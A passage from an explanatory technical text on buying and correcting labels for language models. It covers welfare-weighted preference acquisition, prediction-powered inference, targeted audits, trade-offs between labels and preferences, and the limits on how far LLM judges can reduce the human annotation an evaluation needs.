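A developer can use the weight w(i) to favour a chosen group, such as the patients a medical assistant is meant to serve. The constant ρ sets how much more a gain counts when it goes to someone the labels represent badly. When ρ is 1 and the weights are equal, maximising welfare is the same as maximising average accuracy. Ding and colleagues also use a ρ of −5, which favours people with low scores.

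The developer doesn't know the errors before buying the labels, so Ding and colleagues estimate them by comparing the labelling model with three larger ones:

expected error = m(1 − p)² + (1 − m)p²

Here p is the labelling model's probability that the first response wins, and m is the larger models' average. If p is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the expected error is 0.65. If p is 0.5, the expected error is 0.25 for any m. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule ranks a confident prediction that is far from the larger models' average above an uncertain one.

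Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), repeatedly selects the comparison with the largest expected gain in welfare. The gain is roughly proportional to expected error × w(i) × (U(i) + 0.5)^(ρ − 1). Suppose the labels represent Ana badly and Ben well, but Ben has one comparison with a larger expected error:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Current score, U | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Largest expected error | 0.30 | 0.50 |
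| Priority when maximising the average | 0.30 | **0.50** |
| Priority with ρ at −5 | **0.10** | 0.07 |
| The same, with double weight for Ben | 0.10 | **0.13** |

A developer who wants to maximise average accuracy would buy Ben's label, because it removes more error than Ana's. With ρ set to −5, the developer would buy Ana's label instead, unless Ben belongs to a group that the developer has given double weight.

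Ding and colleagues tested this on simulated people, using stored labels in place of human answers. A 4-billion-parameter model made the predictions, and each method could request labels for 20% of the comparisons. The favoured group was a random 10% of the people. The table gives the results for one of the four main collections, with U multiplied by 100.

| How the budget was spent | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Favoured group |
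|---|---|---|---|
| No labels bought | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| Random comparisons | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| WAPA, maximising the average | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the group and ρ at −5 | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

Maximising the average already helped the worst-represented people a lot, since the largest errors tend to be theirs. With equal weights, changing ρ from 1 to −5 raised their score by less than 0.3 points in all four collections. Changing the weights had a much larger effect. With ρ at 1, doubling the favoured group's weight raised its score by 9 to 10 points, but this used more than a third of the budget on a tenth of the people and made everyone else's labels worse. Lowering ρ to −5 reversed part of the group's gain and most of the others' loss.

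After DPO training on the labels, these choices mattered much less. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of weight and ρ, the trained models' scores on each measure differed by at most 0.13 points. WAPA's lead over random and uncertainty-based selection was at least 0.37 points, so finding the model's mistakes improved the trained model more than deciding whose mistakes to fix first. With the group weighted double and ρ at −5, buying 20% of the labels using WAPA achieved 75–86% of the average improvement from buying all of them, compared with 40–49% when choosing uncertain predictions.

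Thirteen human raters ranked responses by how well they suited the invented profiles. WAPA's responses had about the same average rank as those from the version that used all the true labels, though the fully labelled version came first more often. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings don't measure whether the people being represented would be satisfied. The experiment also assumed that every label cost the same and was correct, whereas real people make mistakes and are harder to recruit from some groups than others.

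The method also depends on the larger models being more accurate than the model that produced the labels. A developer with access to the larger models could use their predictions as the model labels from the start, which would leave fewer errors for WAPA to find. WAPA will overlook any community that all the models get wrong in the same way, so some of the human labels should still come from a random sample of every group.

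## Correcting and auditing model labels with a human sample

A developer can use a random sample of human labels to estimate how far off a judge model's labels are on average, and then correct a result based on those labels. Suppose the developer wants to know how many of an assistant's medical answers leave out an important warning. A judge model checks 100,000 answers and marks 30% as missing one. The developer draws another 500 answers at random from the same source, and both the judge and a pharmacist check them. The judge marks 155. The pharmacist rejects 45 of these and adds 10 that the judge missed, for a total of 120. The pharmacist's count is lower by 35 in 500, or 7 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 7 = 23%.

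The pharmacist's labels alone would have given an estimate of 24%. But the judge marked 31% of the sample as bad, compared with 30% of the full set, so the sample probably had a slightly higher share of bad answers. The corrected estimate adjusts for that.

### The average correction

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave the method its name. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the estimate is:

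estimate = average model label + average of (human label − model label)

The first average covers the large set and the second covers the human sample. If the judge marks 7 points too many answers, the first term is 7 points too high and the second is, on average, −7. This holds however bad the judge is and whatever causes its errors. A bad judge makes the estimate less precise instead:

variance = variance of model labels / N + variance of (human label − model label) / n

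Suppose the true answer is yes for half the examples, and the model labels 90% of examples correctly and is equally likely to err in either direction. With n = 500 human labels alone, the estimated share of yes answers has a standard error of √(0.25 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The difference between the human and model labels is +1 for 5% of examples, −1 for another 5% and zero for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. If the same 500 human labels are used to correct N = 100,000 model labels, the standard error falls to √(0.25 / 100,000 + 0.10 / 500), or 1.4 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take about 1,235 of them. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small human sample, so another million model labels would hardly reduce it.

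If the judge is less than about 75% accurate on such a question, this estimate is less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes the problem by giving the model labels a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × average model label + average of (human label − λ × model label)

The formula does not use the judge at λ = 0 and is the original method at λ = 1. The best λ in the example is about 0.8. The table shows how many human labels the combination is worth.

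| Judge's accuracy | 500 human labels plus 100,000 model labels, λ = 1 | The same, with the best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2,439 | 2,577 |
| 90% | 1,235 | 1,377 |
| 80% | 621 | 779 |
| 70% | 415 | 595 |
| 60% | 312 | 521 |

The developer has to estimate λ from the human sample, which works well with 500 labels but less well with 20.

The best number of model labels depends on their price. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of examples that people should check when λ is 1:

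share = √((price of a model label / price of a human label) × D / (V − D))

V is the variance of the human labels, and D is the average squared difference between the human and model labels. In the example, V is 0.25 and D is 0.10. If a model label costs one cent and a human label $5, people should check 3.7% of the examples. The design above, with 500 human and 100,000 model labels, costs $3,500. Spending the same money on about 660 human labels and 18,000 model labels would lower the standard error from 1.4 to 1.3 points. If the model labels already exist because they are training data, they cost nothing extra, so the developer should use them all.

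### Random audits

The simplest version of this method is a random audit, in which every model label has the same chance of being checked by a person. Labels chosen for human review based on confidence can't serve as a random audit because some labels are more likely to be chosen than others.

The judge also can't have trained on the audit labels. If it did, it will agree with them more often than with new ones, and the correction will be too small. A developer who needs the same labels for training and auditing can split them into parts and use each part to correct a model trained on the others. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) found that this gave more precise estimates than training on half the labels and correcting with the other half.

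If auditors see the judge's label first and tend to accept it, the average correction shrinks towards zero and the estimate keeps part of the judge's bias. Mistakes the auditors share also remain, because the method corrects model labels towards human labels.

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors in a million labels.

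An overall audit can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose the share of answers the judge marks is 20 points too high for drug interactions, which make up a tenth of the data, and 2 points too low for everything else. The overall bias is then only 0.2 points. A random sample of 500 answers would include about 50 on drug interactions, which would give a standard error of nearly 6 points for the bias on that topic if all the errors go the same way. Lowering that to 2.5 points would take about 250 labels on drug interactions.

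Another kind of correction uses the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true yeses that the judge marks yes, and specificity is the share of true noes that it marks no:

corrected share = (judge's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and it marks 30% of answers as positive, the corrected share of positives is (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 25%. This correction needs more human labels when the judge is weak. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a bound under which making the corrected share less biased than the raw one takes about 11 times as many human labels when both rates are 60% as when both are 90%.

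These two rates can change with the assistant being evaluated, because a judge may be more lenient towards answers that resemble its own. Rates measured on one assistant may therefore be wrong for another. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimation and lets them differ between kinds of output. It reports that most existing pipelines either treat the judge's labels as true or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

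### Checking likely errors more often

A random audit spends most of its labels on examples the judge gets right. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, check likely errors more often, then use weights to undo the imbalance. For each example, they calculate:

corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / π

π is the example's chance of a human check. If nobody checks the example, its corrected label is just the model label. The estimate is the average over all examples. An example with a 1 in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 like it, so its correction counts 100 times. If π is the same for every example, this is prediction-powered inference with λ at 1.

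The estimate is most precise when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error, which for yes-or-no labels is the square root of the error rate. In the earlier set of 100,000 judge labels, 30% of the 10,000 low-confidence labels and 4% of the 90,000 high-confidence ones were wrong. The estimate is therefore most precise when people check low-confidence labels at √(0.30 / 0.04), or about 2.7, times the rate of high-confidence ones.

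Suppose every error is a missed warning. The judge marks 20% of the answers, but the true share is 26.6%. The table shows the average result of 500 checks.

| How the developer chooses the 500 checks | Low-confidence checks | High-confidence checks | Errors found | Estimate without weights | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 450 | 33 | 26.6% | 26.6% |
| Likely errors 2.7 times as often | 117 | 383 | 50 | 30.1% | 26.6% |
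| Low-confidence labels only | 500 | 0 | 150 | 50.0% | Impossible |

In the second row, 10.1% of the checked labels are wrong. Adding 10.1 points to the judge's 20% gives 30.1%, which is too high because the sample contains too many hard cases. The weights correct this by counting each low-confidence check as 86 examples and each high-confidence check as 235. Without weights, more checks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still converge to 30.1%. In the third row, weights can't correct the estimate, because the high-confidence labels had no chance of being selected.

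In this example, targeting likely errors lowers the standard error only from 1.15 to 1.06 points, about as much as 100 extra random checks would. Zrnic and Candès found larger savings on real data. Their labels were stored survey answers, census records and laboratory measurements, and they used conventional prediction models instead of a judge.

| Quantity to estimate | Labels saved compared with using human or measured labels alone | Labels saved compared with random checks and the same correction |
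|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | Over 85% | About 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | Over 70% | About 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in California | About 80% | Over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | Over 75% | 20–25% |

Most of the savings in three of the four cases came from using the predictions at all, rather than from choosing what to check.

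Targeted checks can also do worse than random ones. This happened when Zrnic and Candès trained the survey model on only ten answers, because its uncertainty was a poor guide to which answers to check. Updating the model after every 100 new answers fixed the problem, and targeted checks then needed 30–35% fewer labels than random ones.

The model's confident errors cause the most trouble because targeted sampling rarely selects them. If an example with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection is checked and its label is wrong, the correction counts 10,000 times and moves an estimate based on 100,000 examples by 10 points. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the targeted probabilities with uniform ones. With an equal mix and 500 checks, every example has at least a 1 in 400 chance of selection, so correcting one error moves the estimate by at most 0.4 points.

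The mix also compensates for a rule that favors uncertain labels too strongly. For yes-or-no questions, Zrnic and Candès make π proportional to the model's chance of being wrong rather than to the square root of that chance. Their rule checks a label with 70% confidence six times as often as one with 95% confidence, but under their own theory the ratio should be about 2.4 if the confidences are accurate.

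### True labels or cheaper preferences

Sometimes a person can quickly tell which of two models is closer to the truth without working out the exact answer. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, ask how to divide a budget between these quick preferences and true labels. Here a preference compares two model labels for the same example, such as two scores for politeness, and not two responses. If a preference costs one unit, the budget limits both kinds:

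price of a true label × number of true labels + number of preferences ≤ budget

A true label includes the preference, since anyone who knows the right score can see which model came closer.

Preferences can't replace true labels entirely. If two models rate a message 12 and 14 on a scale that goes up to 25, a person who believes the right score is 15 will choose the 14, and so will a person who believes it is 20. Collecting more such preferences won't show whether both models score too low. Dong and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate grows without limit as the share of true labels approaches zero, unless the preferences already contain all the relevant information in the true labels.

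When the developer decides only how many labels of each kind to buy, and not which examples get them, preferences are worth including if:

price of a true label / price of a preference > information added by a true label / information added by a preference

If a true label adds four times as much information as a preference, the developer should buy some preferences once a true label costs more than four times as much.

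Dong and colleagues' method, preference-calibrated active learning (PCAL), uses an initial labelled set to learn the probability with which each example should get a true label, a preference or neither. It then weights the results by those probabilities. They tested it on 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia, which people had rated for politeness, to measure how politeness relates to hedging (phrases such as "maybe" and "I think"). GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the model scores. In each of 100 runs, PCAL learned from 1,000 requests and then allocated an annotation budget across 2,000 others.

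PCAL gave the narrowest confidence intervals, followed by a simpler version that chose only the mix of label types. Both gave narrower intervals than spending the whole budget on true labels, with or without the model scores. All the methods' 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time.

The prices in this experiment favour preferences. Dong and colleagues assumed that a true label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a preference. Each true label was the average of five people's ratings, but someone who compares two politeness scores still has to read the request and judge it. The researchers calculated the preferences from stored human ratings instead of asking people for them, so the preferences contained none of the mistakes that people make when two scores are close. The budget also leaves out the 1,000 labelled requests used to plan the allocation, which would cost as much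 as 100,000 preferences at a ratio of 100 to 1.

### How far correction can cut the human labels

With plenty of model labels and the best λ, the correction saves about ρ² of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and model labels. In the balanced example, ρ² equals (1 − 2e)², the same factor that gave the value of a randomly wrong label in training. Under the training rule, every additional model label adds value, but here more model labels can't raise the saving above ρ². At 90% accuracy the limit is 64%, so 500 human labels with the correction are worth at most 500 / 0.36, or about 1,389, without it.

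For comparing two systems, the correlation that matters is between the metric's score differences and the human score differences. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies this to machine translation. If people score one system's translation of a sentence 10 points above another's, a metric with a positive correlation will tend to score it higher too. The share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.63 saves about 40%. A correlation of -0.63 saves just as much, because squaring removes the sign. In tests on six datasets, having both systems translate the same sentences was generally better than having them translate different ones.

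Model labels often save little human annotation when the task is judging preferences. The Qwen judge in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment agreed with human judgements 62.7% of the time. If its errors were balanced, using it would save only about 6% of the human labels needed to measure a win rate near 50%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a stricter limit in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. When the model being evaluated is at least as good as its judge, ρ² is at most 0.5, so no unbiased correction can cut the human labels needed by more than half, however many model labels the developer adds.

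High agreement doesn't get around this. Suppose the new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's marks agree with the truth 90% of the time. How much the judge helps depends on which marks are wrong:

| Judge's errors per 1,000 answers | ρ² | What 500 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 wrong answers | 0 | 500 |
| Accepts 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones | 0.20 | 623 |
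| Rejects 100 right answers | 0.44 | 900 |

The first judge marks every answer correct. It agrees with the truth 90% of the time but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

The proof assumes that each answer is either right or wrong, that people check a random sample, and that the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's score. In the earlier balanced example, 500 human labels could be worth more than 1,000 because the last condition didn't hold. The judge was 90% accurate, and the share it measured was 50%.

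Dorner and colleagues used stored results to calculate the most human labeling the correction could save. On the MMLU exam questions, the correction helped more than doubling the number of human labels only when leading models judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. It helped less than doubling them even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama-3-70B. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which experts had compared responses, using GPT-4's labels sometimes helped almost as much as doubling the human labels, but never as much.

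Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. With prediction-powered inference, savings are still limited to a factor of two if the judge's calibrated probabilities are no more accurate than the evaluated model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to a factor of four. Larger savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as it can be for code with good tests.

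The proof doesn't cover targeted checks, but they may not beat the limit by much. When Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit separately for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, it exceeded two in only six subjects with Claude judging GPT-4, and in one with Llama-3.1-405B as the judge. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues accept that corrections gain little when the judge isn't accurate enough. They find that choosing which examples people check helps most when some examples are much harder for the judge than others.

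The limit applies to the models developers most need to evaluate, since a company's newest model is often better than any available judge. But halving the number of human labels is still valuable. At $5 a label, collecting 1,000 labels instead of 2,000 saves $5,000.

### Measuring and training need different samples

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) points out that these methods resemble active learning but are meant to estimate a few quantities rather than train a good predictor. The best examples to label are therefore different for the two goals.

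People are evenly split between the two safe answers about ibuprofen described earlier, one brisk and one warm. An acquisition rule based on expected information would rarely pick this pair for training. But a developer measuring a win rate should check such pairs often, because a judge can't predict which answer any one person will prefer.

Near-duplicates also matter differently for measurement and training. If users ask the same question about drug interactions 1,000 times, all 1,000 answers count towards the assistant's error rate, but a few of them may be enough for training. A training sample can leave out easy topics, while a sample for measurement must give every example some chance of selection.

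Leaving out the sampling weights biases a measurement, but applying them in training can cause problems. Hard cases may have been oversampled to give them more attention in training, and restoring the original proportions would partly undo that. Large weights also let a few examples dominate the updates.

In principle, the same correction can apply to a training loss:

corrected loss = average loss on model labels + average of (loss on human label − loss on model label)

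Zrnic and Candès prove that a weighted version of this gives valid confidence intervals for regressions and other problems with a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, and a language model could memorise 500 corrections without learning anything general from them.

The same human labels can both train the judge and support a valid estimate if the developer uses them in the right order. Zrnic and Candès have the current model predict each example before its label arrives, record the example's chance of being selected for labeling, and then train on the label. The estimate stays valid because each prediction comes from a model that hasn't yet trained on that example's label. After the judge has trained on those labels, the developer can't use them to measure the new version's accuracy, so the next audit needs a fresh random sample.
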